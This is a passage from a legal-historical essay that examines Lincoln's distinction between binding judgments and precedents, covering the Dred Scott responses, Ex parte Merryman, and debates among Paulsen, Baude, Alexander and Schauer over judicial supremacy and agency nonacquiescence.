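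Paulsen adds the Emancipation Proclamation of January 1863 to the list of acts against *Dred Scott*. This example is less certain, as he partly concedes. Lincoln issued the Proclamation as a wartime military order against an enemy, and Taney had not ruled on that power. Someone who accepted all of Taney's opinion could still believe that an army may seize its enemies' property.

### Bates on citizenship

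The other main ruling in *Dred Scott*, that Black Americans could not be citizens, came before the administration in a shipping dispute. Federal law allowed only a citizen to command an American vessel in the coasting trade, and a revenue cutter had detained a schooner because its captain was Black. Treasury Secretary Salmon Chase asked Attorney General Edward Bates whether "colored men" could be citizens, and Bates replied on 29 November 1862.

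In his *Opinion of Attorney General Bates on Citizenship*, Bates noted that many people in the country, white and Black, were not citizens for one reason or another, and he reframed Chase's question as whether colour alone made a man legally incapable of citizenship. He thought it did not, and concluded that the free man of colour in Chase's letter was a citizen if he had been born in the United States. Bates had already applied the rule of birth to immigrant families in *Citizenship of Children Born in the United States of Alien Parents*, an opinion of 1 September 1862, which held that such children were citizens from birth even if their parents had never become citizens.

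Bates's November opinion narrowed the *Dred Scott* ruling instead of rejecting it. He said he was not questioning the validity of the judgment, but he denied that the case had decided Chase's question. In his account, the judgment reached only Sanford's original objection, that a man of Scott's particular descent was not a citizen of Missouri and so could not bring that suit. He held that anything the justices had said beyond this point had no authority as a decision. *Circumventing the Dred Scott Decision*, the 1997 article on the episode by McClure, Johnsen and colleagues, is aptly titled. The historian Doris Kearns Goodwin, whom Paulsen quotes, is less careful than Bates was when she sums up the opinion as finding that "the *Dred Scott* decision was wrong".

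The narrowing succeeds easily against what Taney wrote about the territories, which had nothing to do with a ship's captain, but it is much less convincing on citizenship. Taney held that Scott was not a citizen of Missouri because no descendant of enslaved Africans could be a citizen in the constitutional sense. That rule was the reason for the judgment, so it is a holding on any ordinary definition, and it would cover nearly every Black American. Bates's rewritten question helped him here, since Taney had based his rule on descent from slaves and Bates asked only about colour.

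He could have made better arguments. By Graber's count, only three of the nine justices had explicitly endorsed Taney's reasoning on citizenship. He could also have argued that Taney was interpreting the word "citizen" in the Constitution's clause on federal lawsuits, and that Congress might have meant something different by it in a shipping law.

Even so, Bates did more than Congress to give the Court the "consideration" Lincoln had promised. He discussed the case, accepted the judgment, and explained why he thought the government could act as it did. The practical result was the same as if he had called the ruling wrong, because the administration now treated free Black people born in the country as citizens.

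### Patents and passports

Writers on this subject often say that Lincoln's government issued patents and passports to Black Americans in defiance of *Dred Scott*. Paulsen says it granted them "patents and visas", for which citizenship was a legal requirement. He presumably means passports, because a country does not issue visas to its own citizens. The article in National Review says Lincoln instructed the State Department to issue passports to free Black Americans on request, but cites no source.

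The only primary record Paulsen cites for this claim is a State Department letter of 4 November 1856. It was written four months before the decision and more than four years before Lincoln took office, so it cannot show what his administration did. The other two references are modern law review articles. The claim may well be true, at least for the period after Bates's opinion, when a clerk would have struggled to justify refusing a passport to a Black applicant born in the United States. But the Act of 1862 and Bates's opinion are much better evidence of how the government treated the ruling.

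### Why no court tested the Act, and how the amendments ended the matter

The 1862 ban could have produced the case that Republicans needed to get *Dred Scott* overruled, but nobody challenged it. A court can rule on an Act only when someone it affects brings a case, and this one affected almost nobody. According to the New York Times essay, it freed few slaves, if any. By then, many of the slaveholders who might have wanted to take slaves west lived in the Confederacy and were at war with the government whose courts they would have needed.

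If a case had reached the Court quickly, the result would have been uncertain. Four of the six justices who had voted down the Missouri Compromise were still on the Court when Lincoln signed the Act. By the end of 1864, Taney had died, Chase had replaced him as Chief Justice, and Lincoln had appointed five justices in all. The Court had changed as Republicans had hoped in 1858, but it then had no case in which to overrule Dred Scott.

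The Thirteenth Amendment, ratified in December 1865, abolished slavery throughout the United States and made the argument over slavery in the territories pointless. In April 1866 Congress passed a Civil Rights Act declaring that nearly everyone born in the country was a citizen. This contradicted Taney's other main holding, and some members of Congress doubted that a statute could override that holding. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in July 1868, removed the doubt by putting much the same rule into the Constitution. In 1873 the Supreme Court acknowledged that the amendment had overturned *Dred Scott* on citizenship.

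The country therefore got rid of the decision by constitutional amendment, the one method that Lincoln had allowed in 1857 even against a fully settled precedent. An amendment had looked hopeless then because the slave states could block it. The war removed that obstacle, and eight of the twenty-seven states whose votes ratified the Thirteenth Amendment had belonged to the Confederacy.

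## Whether the line holds: Lincoln, Taney and the Merryman case

The slavery ban of 1862 and Bates's opinion on citizenship went against the Court's reasoning in *Dred Scott*, but neither broke a court order. Lincoln's promise to accept judgments had met a harder test a year earlier, in the first weeks of the Civil War, when Chief Justice Taney ordered an army general to bring a prisoner to court and the general did not comply. Paulsen thinks that in this case, *Ex parte Merryman*, Lincoln gave up the distinction between judgment and precedent because he found that nobody could maintain it under pressure.

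### The arrest and the writ

South Carolina attacked Fort Sumter on 12 April 1861, and three days later Lincoln called for 75,000 militiamen. Virginia, just south of Washington, soon voted to secede. Maryland bordered the capital on its other sides and had many secessionists. On 19 April a mob in Baltimore attacked a Massachusetts regiment that was changing trains on its way to Washington. Marylanders then destroyed railway bridges and cut telegraph lines, and for nearly a week the capital was almost under siege.

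On 27 April Lincoln authorised Winfield Scott, the commanding general, to suspend the writ of habeas corpus near the military line between Philadelphia and Washington if resistance there made it necessary for public safety. The writ orders a jailer to bring a prisoner to court and explain the legal basis for holding him, so that a judge can decide whether to order his release. The Constitution allows the government to suspend the "privilege" of the writ in a rebellion or invasion when public safety requires it, but does not say who may do so. Lincoln's order cited no statute, and he did not publish it.

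At about two in the morning on 25 May, soldiers arrested John Merryman, a landowner and president of the Baltimore County Commission, and took him to Fort McHenry. They suspected him of being an officer in a secessionist militia that had destroyed bridges. That weekend his lawyers took a petition to Taney's home in Washington. On Sunday 26 May Taney issued a writ to General George Cadwalader, whose command included the fort. It required Cadwalader to appear in a Baltimore courtroom at eleven the next morning, explain the detention and produce Merryman. The general received it late that afternoon.

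Cadwalader sent a colonel with a written answer but did not send Merryman. In it, Cadwalader argued that the president had authorised the suspension, and asked for a postponement so that he could consult Lincoln. Taney refused to wait and ordered the federal marshal to bring in Cadwalader for contempt of court. The marshal went to the fort on the morning of 28 May but could not get past the gate.

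Later that day, Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus. He had a respectable argument, since the suspension clause is in the article of the Constitution that deals mainly with Congress. Paulsen thinks that, apart from the emergency, Taney may have had the better reading. Taney filed a longer written opinion on 1 June, concluding that Merryman was entitled to immediate release. He also claimed that a president who helps to enforce the law "acts in subordination to judicial authority".

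Taney's final order was much more modest. He wrote that "a force too strong for me to overcome" had resisted his process, the legal term for a court's writs and summonses. So he directed the clerk to file the papers and send a copy to Lincoln, who would "determine what measures he will take" to have the courts' process respected.

### The answers of 4 and 5 July

Lincoln replied in a message to Congress on 4 July. He asked whether he should let "all the laws, but one" go unexecuted, and the government itself fall to pieces, to avoid violating that one. But he did not believe he had violated any law. He argued that the Constitution did not say who could suspend habeas corpus, and that the clause was plainly meant for emergencies. He said its framers could not have intended a danger to run its course until Congress met, because rebels might prevent Congress from meeting at all.

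Lincoln left it to Attorney General Bates to discuss whether a president must obey a judge who rejects these arguments. Bates's opinion of 5 July considered whether the president could have people arrested and held on suspicion of helping the rebels, and whether he could refuse to obey a writ requiring "him or his agent" to produce such a prisoner and justify the detention.

Bates answered yes to both. He argued that the framers had divided power among three equal branches because they feared concentrating it in one. If judges could determine the extent of their own powers and those of the other two branches, they would control the whole government. He therefore concluded that a judge could not order the president to submit to his judgment and punish him for refusing.

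Chief Justice William Rehnquist, in a book on wartime civil liberties, called this "not a very good opinion" and said *Marbury v. Madison* had refuted it long before. Paulsen replies that *Marbury* did not claim judicial supremacy. He also argues that a court cannot refute a challenge to its authority just by asserting that authority.

The army held Merryman until it transferred him to the civilian authorities, who indicted him for treason on 10 July and released him on bail a few days later. No jury ever tried him, partly because Taney, as the senior federal circuit judge for Maryland, kept postponing the state's treason cases.

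### Was there an order to defy?

Paulsen presents *Merryman* as arguably the only true case of a president openly refusing to carry out a court's decree. In his account, Lincoln refused to abide by a final judgment. In *Lincoln and Habeas*, the law professor John Yoo (2009) called it "outright presidential defiance". Many judges and historians have described the case similarly.

In *Ex Parte Merryman*, Seth Barrett Tillman (2015), a law lecturer in Ireland, found from the record that Taney concluded Merryman should go free but did not order anyone to release him. Tillman adds that Lincoln could not have violated the final order because it let Lincoln choose what measures to take. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, called Paulsen's version the conventional wisdom and concluded that it appeared to be wrong.

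Lincoln was not a party to the case either. Only Cadwalader was, and the marshal never served Lincoln with any papers. Tillman (2019), in *Merryman Redux*, finds no good evidence that Lincoln knew of the proceedings before 30 May, when he met the federal prosecutor for Maryland. By then the hearing was over, so nobody could still obey the order to produce Merryman there. Critics have also asked why Lincoln did not appeal. Tillman answers that there was nothing to appeal, because the losing side appeals against an order and Taney's final order required nothing of Cadwalader.

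Tillman concedes that General Cadwalader disobeyed the original writ, but denies that this amounted to defiance. Taney had issued the writ after hearing only Merryman's side. Cadwalader's defence was that the writ did not apply to Merryman because habeas corpus had been suspended. He would have given up that defence before any judge had considered it if he had handed Merryman over. Tillman compares him to someone who receives an emergency injunction without a hearing and risks punishment to contest it.

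Tillman's example of real defiance is Andrew Jackson. As a general in New Orleans during the War of 1812, Jackson jailed a federal judge for granting habeas corpus to one of Jackson's prisoners. The judge later fined him $1,000. In the 1840s Taney, who had been Jackson's attorney general, wrote to him that the fine was "most unjustly imposed".

Tillman is right that Taney did not order Merryman's release. This matters for Lincoln's consistency because he had accepted in his inaugural address that the Court's decisions bind the parties "as to the object of that suit". The object of Merryman's suit was his freedom, so without an order for his release, Lincoln had no judgment to disobey.

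Tillman's defence of the army is less convincing. It explains Cadwalader's conduct on the first day, when no judge had heard his legal argument, but not why the marshal was still outside the gate the next morning, after Taney had rejected that argument. Tillman questions whether anyone has shown that Cadwalader himself sent the marshal away, but someone in the army did. The officer in charge of the fort had also written to another federal judge on 14 May explaining why he could not comply with a writ of habeas corpus. Whatever Lincoln knew in May, Bates claimed in July that the president could refuse to obey such writs.

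The reasons for obeying judgments also apply to a writ to produce a prisoner, even though the writ is not a judgment. If a jailer can ignore the first order, the judge has little reason to issue a second. Tillman cites two later cases as evidence that people at the time knew *Merryman* had granted no relief. In New York in 1861, a federal judge followed Taney's example by taking no action on a writ. In 1863 the chief justice of Wisconsin thought a general had no good reason for holding a prisoner, but delayed enforcement to avoid "serious and most unfortunate collisions" with the army. These cases also suggest that the army's refusal in Baltimore had made judges reluctant to give orders they could not enforce.

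### Paulsen's argument that the distinction collapses

Even if Lincoln never disobeyed a judgment, he may have had no good reason to think that he should obey one. His argument about oaths at Jonesboro raised this problem. If an officer's oath is to the Constitution as he understands it, why should he carry out a judgment he believes to be unconstitutional? Paulsen answers that he need not, and his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

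1. The three branches are equal, and the Constitution does not make the courts' reading of it binding on the other two.
2. A president who is convinced that the Court has misread the Constitution may therefore follow his own reading in the next case. Lincoln said this about *Dred Scott*.
3. The judgment in the present case depends on the same misreading.
4. Enforcing that judgment would make the president act on a reading he believes to be false, just as following the precedent would.
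5. He is therefore no more bound by the judgment than by the precedent.

Paulsen also argues that if the president must obey every judgment, however wrong, the distinction between judgments and opinions could disappear. A court deciding an ordinary case could include in its judgment an order that the government follow all the court's constitutional opinions in every future decision. A president who had promised to obey judgments would then have to follow those opinions too. Paulsen believes Taney came close to this in *Merryman* by claiming that presidents are subordinate to judges.

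On this view, the only consistent positions are that the courts bind the president in everything or that they bind him in nothing. Paulsen takes the second position and calls the president's right to refuse a judgment "the Merryman Power". The law professor David Strauss agrees that either judgments and opinions both bind or neither does, but he reasons that since nearly everyone accepts that judgments bind, opinions must bind too. Hartnett, who insists that opinions are not orders, takes no position on whether a president may disobey a judgment.

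### Baude's answer

In *The Judgment Power* (2008), the law professor William Baude replies to both sides that judgments have a special status that does not depend on judicial supremacy. Article III of the Constitution gives federal courts "the judicial power". Baude argues that when the Constitution was written, this meant the power to make a final decision in a dispute between parties, even if the judge got the law or the facts wrong. His evidence includes English practice and the secure tenure that the Constitution gives federal judges.

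Baude also relies on the private law of judgments, under which the loser of a lawsuit is bound even if the judge was wrong. The president and Congress do not exercise judicial power, so they have no more authority over the result than the loser does. A higher court can change the result on appeal because it is part of the judiciary.

This answers the fourth step of Paulsen's argument. A president can enforce a judgment he thinks mistaken without adopting its reading of the Constitution. He enforces it because the Constitution gives courts the power to end the dispute, even if they decide it wrongly. His oath to the Constitution includes Article III, which grants that power. Similarly, a player who accepts a penalty need not believe there was a foul, or play the rest of the match by the referee's theory of what a foul is.

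The equality of the branches does not rule this out either. Baude points to the enrolled-bill doctrine, under which courts accept that Congress passed a bill once the presiding officers of both houses have signed it as passed. In 1892 the Supreme Court said it did this out of respect for "coequal and independent departments". Treating one of Congress's decisions as final did not make the judges subordinate to it. Paulsen himself allows that Bates's conclusion follows only if the Constitution contains no rule requiring the president to obey judicial orders, and Baude claims that Article III is such a rule. The dispute is therefore mainly about what "judicial power" meant in the 1780s, which logic alone cannot settle.

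Under Baude's rule, a judgment binds only if the court had jurisdiction. If a federal trial court in California conducted a president's impeachment trial, its judgment would bind nobody. A court also needs authority over the people it commands, and it cannot command anyone outside the case.

This limit also answers most of Paulsen's second argument. An order requiring the government to follow all of a court's opinions from then on would decide disputes that no one had yet brought, between people who were not before the court. On Baude's account, the court would have no power to issue such an order, and Lincoln's promise would not cover it, because he accepted judgments as binding only on the parties to a suit and only as to the object of that suit.

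The line between judgment and precedent is harder to draw in some cases. A judge hearing a suit against a cabinet secretary might order her to stop applying an unlawful rule to anyone, which would give one judgment much of the effect of a precedent. Congress keeps some control over such orders. In *Miller v. French* (2000), the Supreme Court let Congress change the future effect of an injunction about prison conditions, although Congress could not disturb the underlying judgment. Paulsen has shown that a judge can write a judgment broad enough to blur the line, but this does not mean that the line is missing in a case about one prisoner or one debt.

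### The exception in Merryman's case

The jurisdiction exception might excuse the army, because it is unclear which court Taney was acting for. He filed his papers with the federal Circuit Court in Maryland, but many scholars think he was acting alone as a Supreme Court justice, under a 1789 statute that let individual justices issue writs of habeas corpus. The historian Mark Neely argues that this provision was unconstitutional because it gave the Supreme Court original jurisdiction beyond what the Constitution allows. If he is right, Taney had no jurisdiction, and Cadwalader could ignore the writ under Baude's rule. Other scholars, including Hartnett, think a single justice can validly issue one.

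The suspension might also have removed Taney's jurisdiction, but the Supreme Court's later reasoning in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866) counts against this. The Court explained that suspending the privilege of the writ does not suspend the writ itself. A judge can still issue it and the jailer must still respond, but a valid suspension gives the jailer a good reason to keep the prisoner. On that view, Lincoln's order gave Cadwalader an argument to make in court but did not entitle him to disregard the court. However, Tillman notes that Lincoln's April order referred to suspending "the writ", and that Lincoln described it as suspending the privilege only in July. Tillman thinks suspending the writ itself would stop a judge from granting it.

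So the exception may cover the army's refusal, but only on a disputed reading of the statute or of the suspension. Lincoln also did not invoke it. He argued that the suspension was lawful, which would mean Taney was wrong, but under Baude's rule a wrong decision still binds. Bates came closer to invoking the exception when he denied that a judge could command the president at all, but Taney's writ was directed to a general.

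The case also shows a weakness in Baude's rule, because someone has to decide whether the court had jurisdiction. If the court's own view is final, judges can extend their authority by claiming jurisdiction. If the president decides, he can present almost any disagreement as an objection to jurisdiction, and Bates's argument shows how easily a lawyer can do this. The exception is still much narrower than Paulsen's, because a president relying on it has to show that the court could not hear the case, and thinking the ruling mistaken is not enough.

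### Did Lincoln grow more radical?

Paulsen describes Lincoln's views as hesitant and moderate in 1857, firmer in the debates with Douglas, and most radical in *Merryman*. He admits that Lincoln never stated this last position and infers it from Lincoln's silence and inaction. The inference is weak because Lincoln told Congress he had not broken the law, and he could have said that while accepting that courts bind the parties before them, if he believed no order had bound him. Bates did deny that judges could command the president, and Lincoln had told Congress to expect Bates's opinion, but Lincoln did not repeat that argument himself.

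The ban of June 1862 does not show a further change either, because Lincoln had promised in 1858 to vote for one. His tone towards the Court hardened over these years, and his view of precedents changed, since by 1861 he had stopped saying that settled ones should control policy. But *Merryman* is Paulsen's only evidence that Lincoln changed his mind about judgments, and the case contained no judgment for him to disobey.

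Paulsen believes Lincoln had no real choice, because obeying Taney would have meant accepting that presidents must implement whatever courts order, and the next order might have forbidden the war. But Lincoln's own distinction between judgment and precedent gave him another option. He could have had Merryman brought before Taney, and freed him if Taney ordered it, while continuing to hold other suspects on his own reading of the Constitution. Each of them would have had to sue, just as slaveholders would have had to sue under a new ban on slavery in the territories.

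In practice this option would have helped Lincoln little. Taney's reasoning covered every civilian whom the army held under Lincoln's order, and any of them could have petitioned the same judge. Lincoln had justified obeying wrong judgments by arguing that the harm stayed within one case. That assumption was unsafe in Maryland in the spring of 1861, where a few released men could burn the bridges again and there was no time to persuade the Court to change its mind. The war therefore weakened Lincoln's practical reason for obeying judgments, but not the logical difference between a judgment and a precedent. Baude's reason is less vulnerable because it does not depend on the harm being small.

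### Necessity as a separate defence

Lincoln made a different kind of argument when he asked about "all the laws, but one." He assumed for the moment that the president had broken a binding law, and asked whether saving the government could justify it. Someone who pleads necessity in this way does not deny that the law applied to him. The federal judge Richard Posner similarly thought Lincoln broke the law in *Merryman* but was no less justified than Gandhi or Martin Luther King.

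The plea is therefore compatible with Lincoln's distinction. A president can hold that judgments always bind and that an extreme danger might still excuse him for breaking one, just as a driver who speeds to a hospital does not deny that there is a speed limit. But Paulsen turns the excuse into a standing power by attributing to Lincoln the view that a president may refuse any decree he thinks incorrect whenever obeying it would meaningfully harm important national interests. That threshold is much lower than the danger Lincoln described, of the government going "to pieces", since presidents can claim harm to an important national interest in almost any year.

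Necessity also has to justify the particular act. Lincoln used it to defend suspending habeas corpus in April, when mobs had cut the capital off from the North. It is harder to apply to the refusal to bring Merryman to a courthouse a month later. The fort's commander had complained on 14 May of the "ferocious spirit" towards the army in Baltimore, so moving a prisoner through the city carried some risk. But Cadwalader's colonel reached the hearing, and Cadwalader's written answer relied on the president's authority and asked for more time, without citing danger in the streets. Taney could have given him a few days, which might have avoided the confrontation.

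## The case for following precedents: settlement, equal treatment and cost

Baude argues that a president must obey a judgment he thinks wrong, because the Constitution gives courts the power to end a dispute even when they decide it wrongly. Defenders of judicial supremacy question why only the parties should be bound. If a mistaken judgment can bind the person who lost, they argue, a mistaken opinion might bind Congress and the president for much the same reason. In *On Extrajudicial Constitutional Interpretation* (1997), the law professors Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer defended this view when most scholars and officials had given up on it. Their argument is a more careful version of Douglas's 1858 argument about taking disputes to a tribunal, and Hartnett wrote his article in reply.

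### The settlement argument

Alexander and Schauer (2000), in *Defending Judicial Supremacy*, restated the argument for their critics. It has six steps:

1. People disagree about what ought to be done, and a central purpose of law is to settle such disagreements so that they can act together.
2. A constitution settles some questions more firmly than a statute does, because it is harder to change.
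3. A settlement works only if people follow it when they think it mistaken. Someone who follows only the laws he agrees with is following his own opinion.
4. People also disagree about what the Constitution means, so the text alone leaves many questions open.
5. To settle those questions, there must be one interpreter whose reading everyone else follows, including people who think it wrong.
6. The Supreme Court is better suited to this role than Congress or the president.

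Alexander and Schauer concluded that all other officials should give the Court's reading of the Constitution the same authority as the Constitution itself. Their example was Bill Clinton, who was president when they wrote. The Twenty-Second Amendment barred him from a third term, whether or not he thought the amendment wise. They thought that if Congress sent him a bill that plainly contradicted a recent, unanimous decision on free speech, he should likewise refuse to sign it, even if he was sure the justices had misread the First Amendment.

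Officials may still say that the Court is wrong. A senator can attack a decision in speeches while obeying it in her votes, just as a driver can keep to 55 miles an hour while campaigning for a limit of 70. Under this rule, Lincoln could have said everything he said about *Dred Scott*, but he could not have cast the vote he promised in Chicago for a territorial ban on slavery.

Alexander and Schauer accept Hartnett's evidence that the framers never meant the Court to be the supreme interpreter, and they are willing to assume that the Constitution itself rejects the idea. But they argue that the Constitution has authority today only because Americans accept it. To illustrate, they announced in their article that they had signed a constitution making themselves its supreme interpreters. It met all its own conditions for taking effect, but it binds nobody because nobody accepts it. If Americans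 now accept the Court as final interpreter, they say, that rule is as constitutional as the document of 1787.

This is a good answer to Hartnett, but it makes judicial supremacy depend on what people accept at a given time. In 1858 a party strong enough to win the next presidential election rejected the Court's authority over slavery in the territories. So on Alexander and Schauer's reasoning, Lincoln may not have broken a constitutional rule, even if a senator who did the same in 2000 would have.

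Critics attacked the sixth step most, arguing that even if someone has to settle constitutional questions, it could be Congress. Alexander and Schauer answer that the Court has only nine members, who serve for life, follow precedent and are fairly well insulated from elections, so its answers should change less. Some critics point out how often the Court reverses itself, but Alexander and Schauer reply that the size of the changes matters too. An electricity supply that always varies between 108 and 112 volts is steadier than one that stays close to 110 for six days and jumps to 154 on the seventh. They admit that nobody has measured whether the Court is steadier than Congress, and they regret having called their 1997 inquiry "neither empirical nor historical".

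The arguments for following precedent are most persuasive when applied to minor officials. If nobody outside a case had to follow the Court's reasoning, a police officer who disliked its rules on search warrants could skip the warrant whenever he thought he could get away with it. The person whose house he searched would find out too late to prevent it. Lincoln was thinking of presidents and members of Congress, who make policy in public and whose laws people can often challenge before much harm is done.

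Their rule also makes it harder to correct the Court's mistakes. They tentatively suggest that the justices should overrule a precedent when it is both wrong and harmful, but the justices need a case to do it in. The justices could overrule *Humphrey's Executor* in 2026 because a president had fired Slaughter, a commissioner whom that precedent protected. If he had followed it, she would have kept her job and had no reason to sue. Sometimes the victims of a bad precedent can bring the case themselves, as Black parents did in *Brown* by suing school boards that were following *Plessy*. Enslaved people in the territories could not, because *Dred Scott* had also shut them out of the federal courts.

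### *Dred Scott* as the hardest case

Anyone who argues that officials should follow the Court even when it is wrong has to address whether Lincoln should have followed *Dred Scott*. If he should have, judicial supremacy would have required an antislavery majority in Congress to let slavery spread across the West. If he was right not to, officials may sometimes act on their own reading of the Constitution.

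In 1997 Alexander and Schauer took the second course, arguing that the duty to follow the Court is real but "overrideable", meaning that a strong enough reason can outweigh it. In their view, Lincoln did wrong by disobeying, but losing the war would have been a greater wrong.

Emily Sherwin's *Ducking Dred Scott* (1998) accepts nearly everything else in their argument. Sherwin, also a law professor, is willing to assume that the benefits of a general practice of obedience outweigh the harm from the Court's errors, even errors it never corrects. But she objects that people get those benefits only from a rule they follow every time it applies. She calls a duty that officials may set aside when they see good enough reasons "not a serious rule". It is one consideration among several, and each official decides how much weight to give it.

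If a speed limit told drivers to keep to 55 unless they had a good reason to go faster, each driver would have to judge his own reasons, and nobody could predict how fast traffic would move. Alexander and Schauer had promised to settle disputes by taking this kind of judgment away from officials.

In 2000 they replied that the Court and an official are in different positions. The Court is right to demand absolute obedience, because everyone gains if people generally obey. But an official cannot give up his own moral judgment, so he may be morally right to refuse in a particular case. They see no contradiction in saying that the Court was right to demand Lincoln's obedience and that he was right to disobey.

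The reply is consistent, but it doesn't restore the settlement they wanted. Under it, an official may disobey when disobedience is morally right, and he has to judge for himself when that is. A governor who sincerely believed in segregation would reach the wrong answer by the same reasoning that led Lincoln to the right one. We can still distinguish the two men by asking whose cause was just, but the settlement argument was supposed to make that question unnecessary.

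The appeal to the war is also weak, because Lincoln refused to accept *Dred Scott* as a political rule in 1857 and 1858, before the war began. He said then that the decision would help slavery spread, a reason that did not depend on secession.

### Are opinions rules or explanations?

Thomas Merrill (1993), in *Judicial Opinions as Binding Law and as Explanations for Judgments*, thought the labels "judicial supremacy" and "departmentalism" were too broad to show where the two sides disagree. Most people on both sides accept that the executive must enforce valid final judgments. They disagree about whether an opinion is a kind of law, whose holding binds the president in later dealings with people who were never in the case, or only an explanation of the court's judgment, which an official outside the case can learn from but need not obey.

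Hartnett defended the second view by comparing an opinion to a parent's reasons for sending a child to bed. Alexander and Schauer answer that a reason is always broader than the result it supports. If a judge rules for a protester "because people have a right to protest in public parks", the judge has stated a rule that covers every protester and every public park, and a park keeper can follow it as easily as any other rule.

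This works for their example, but many opinions are less simple. In *Tidewater*, the justices' opinions together supported the opposite result from their votes. Alexander and Schauer acknowledge the difficulty and want the justices to write clearer rules, divide less often and care more about speaking with one voice. They concede that their view, unlike Hartnett's, would require the Court to change how it works.

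They also point to the Court's workload. In its 1998 term the Court gave full consideration to 94 cases and declined to hear 7,015 others. If its main job were to decide disputes, they remark, it would be the least efficient agency in government. Its behaviour makes more sense if it chooses cases in order to state rules for everyone else. But the Court's freedom to choose cases is in tension with their claim that it settles questions well partly because it "cannot pick its agenda". It has to wait for someone to bring a case, but it can then choose from thousands.

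The Court got much of this freedom from the Judiciary Act of 1925, which the justices had drafted to get rid of trivial appeals. Cases the Court was obliged to hear accounted for 71 per cent of its full opinions in the 1921 term and 38 per cent in the 1928 term, according to Robert Post's *The Supreme Court's Crisis of Authority* (2025). Post, a law professor at Yale, argues that the Act encouraged the Court to treat its cases as opportunities to announce law. He thinks people accept courts mainly because courts settle disputes fairly, and that a court loses people's trust when it openly makes policy.

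If Post is right, Alexander and Schauer's remedy could defeat its purpose. They want the Court to act more openly as a rule-maker so that its opinions will settle more. But they also say the Court's authority rests on public acceptance, and Post thinks open rule-making puts that acceptance at risk. In support of their view, Alexander and Schauer point out that Americans went on treating the Court's very unpopular rulings against New Deal laws and school prayer as authoritative.

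### What it costs to obey judgments only

A hypothetical example shows the practical case for following precedents. Suppose an agency has wrongly withheld $5,000 from each of 10,000 people with identical claims, and 5 per cent of them sue and win. If the agency obeys every judgment but pays no one else, 500 people get their money and 9,500 get nothing. The agency keeps $47.5 million that it owes, even though courts have ruled against it 500 times.

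The agency also has a financial reason to carry on. Suppose it spends $10,000 defending each suit. The 500 suits have cost it $7.5 million in legal fees and payments, compared with $50 million to pay everyone at the start. The agency saves money unless more than a third of the 10,000 go to court. If the other 9,500 sue, the government will spend $95 million on lawyers trying to avoid paying $47.5 million, which it will still have to pay.

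The people who sue are also unlikely to be a fair sample of those the ruling could help, because they tend to be the ones who know about it and can find a lawyer. Missouri's old freedom suits had the same defect. After *Rachel v. Walker*, no court had ordered the master of another woman who had been held on free soil to release her until she sued him and won.

When an agency acts like this deliberately, lawyers call it *nonacquiescence*. The agency obeys the judgment for the person who won but refuses to apply the court's reasoning to others. In *The Merryman Power* (1993), Paulsen counted nonacquiescence among the most important separation-of-powers disputes of the time.

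The best-known example comes from the Social Security Administration, which pays federal disability benefits. In 1980 Congress told it to check regularly whether recipients were still disabled, and over the next few years it stopped payments to hundreds of thousands of them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the agency could not end someone's benefits without evidence that her condition had improved. The agency disagreed. It accepted the judgments for the individuals who had won, but announced that it would keep using its own test for everyone else, including people in the Ninth Circuit's states.

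A claimant there who reached the appeals court could expect to win, because that court had already rejected the agency's test. But she first had to go through the agency's internal appeals, often with no income and too ill to work. Many people in that position give up. In *Lopez v. Heckler*, a class action over the policy, one appeals judge compared it to nullification, the claim some states made before the Civil War that they could refuse to recognise federal laws. Congress ended this dispute in 1984 by writing an improvement test into the statute, but it did not forbid nonacquiescence.

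An agency has a respectable reason to ignore an appeals court's rulings outside that court's region. The federal appeals courts often disagree, and a national programme cannot follow all of them. In *United States v. Mendoza* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government, after losing on a point of law, may argue it again against a different opponent. If the first loss ended the matter everywhere, the justices would rarely see how several courts had handled a hard question before taking it up themselves.

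This reason is much weaker within one circuit. The agency may want to preserve a uniform national rule while it asks the Supreme Court to intervene or tries to persuade the appeals court to change its mind. That could justify a short delay and a few test cases. But if the agency has stopped seeking a reversal, it is only relying on most people not to sue.

Following precedents also spreads the courts' mistakes. If the first judge in the invented example had wrongly ruled for the agency, a strict rule of precedent would have defeated all 10,000 claims. Lincoln worried about errors of this kind, and the Social Security claimants suffered from the opposite problem.

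### *Brown*, Little Rock and *Cooper v. Aaron*

*Brown v. Board of Education* decided lawsuits against a few school districts. Officials elsewhere in the South said that the decision was the law only of those cases and did not govern their schools, because they had not been parties. In form, this was Lincoln's position on *Dred Scott*. Alexander and Schauer remark that the view behind Lincoln's refusal also produced much of the resistance to *Brown*.

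Black families bore the burden, as the 9,500 people do in the invented example. The South had thousands of school districts, and parents who sued one of them risked their jobs and sometimes their lives. Ten years after *Brown*, only about 1 per cent of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children.

The resistance in Little Rock, Arkansas, went beyond anything Lincoln had defended. A federal court had approved the school board's plan to admit Black pupils to Central High School in September 1957. Governor Orval Faubus sent the state's National Guard to keep nine of them out, and President Dwight Eisenhower later sent soldiers to get them in. The board then asked for a delay of two and a half years because of the turmoil. The Supreme Court refused in *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958). Its opinion is still the only majority opinion that all nine justices have signed,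 according to the law professor Steve Vladeck in *152. Non-Party Relief and Judicial Supremacy*.

The board was a party to the lawsuit and had to carry out the plan, so the justices could have relied on the rule that parties must obey judgments. They also answered the governor and legislature, who claimed that *Brown* did not bind them. The justices reasoned that the Constitution is the supreme law of the land and that, under *Marbury*, the federal courts are supreme in explaining what it means. They concluded that *Brown*'s reading of the Fourteenth Amendment was also supreme law, which every state official had sworn to support.

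The reasoning in *Cooper* gives the Court's reading of the Constitution the same authority as the Constitution itself, without showing that it has that authority. Douglas reasoned the same way when he called Lincoln a perjured man. Even Alexander and Schauer, who defend the rule in *Cooper*, say the Court cannot establish its own supremacy by asserting it. Vladeck thinks the justices may have reached the right result, but he calls their steps "overstated and incomplete".

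The law professor Josh Blackman argues that *Cooper* blurred the distinction between judgments and precedents. In the opinion's first pages, the justices describe the governor's claim as a denial that state officials must obey federal court orders, and then, as if it were the same thing, as a claim that the holding in *Brown* did not bind him. Lincoln had rejected the first claim but made the second himself about *Dred Scott*. Treating the two claims as one let the justices use the strong arguments against defying court orders to condemn all resistance to *Brown*. It also made it easier for later officials to call any disagreement with an opinion lawless, which Hartnett complained about.

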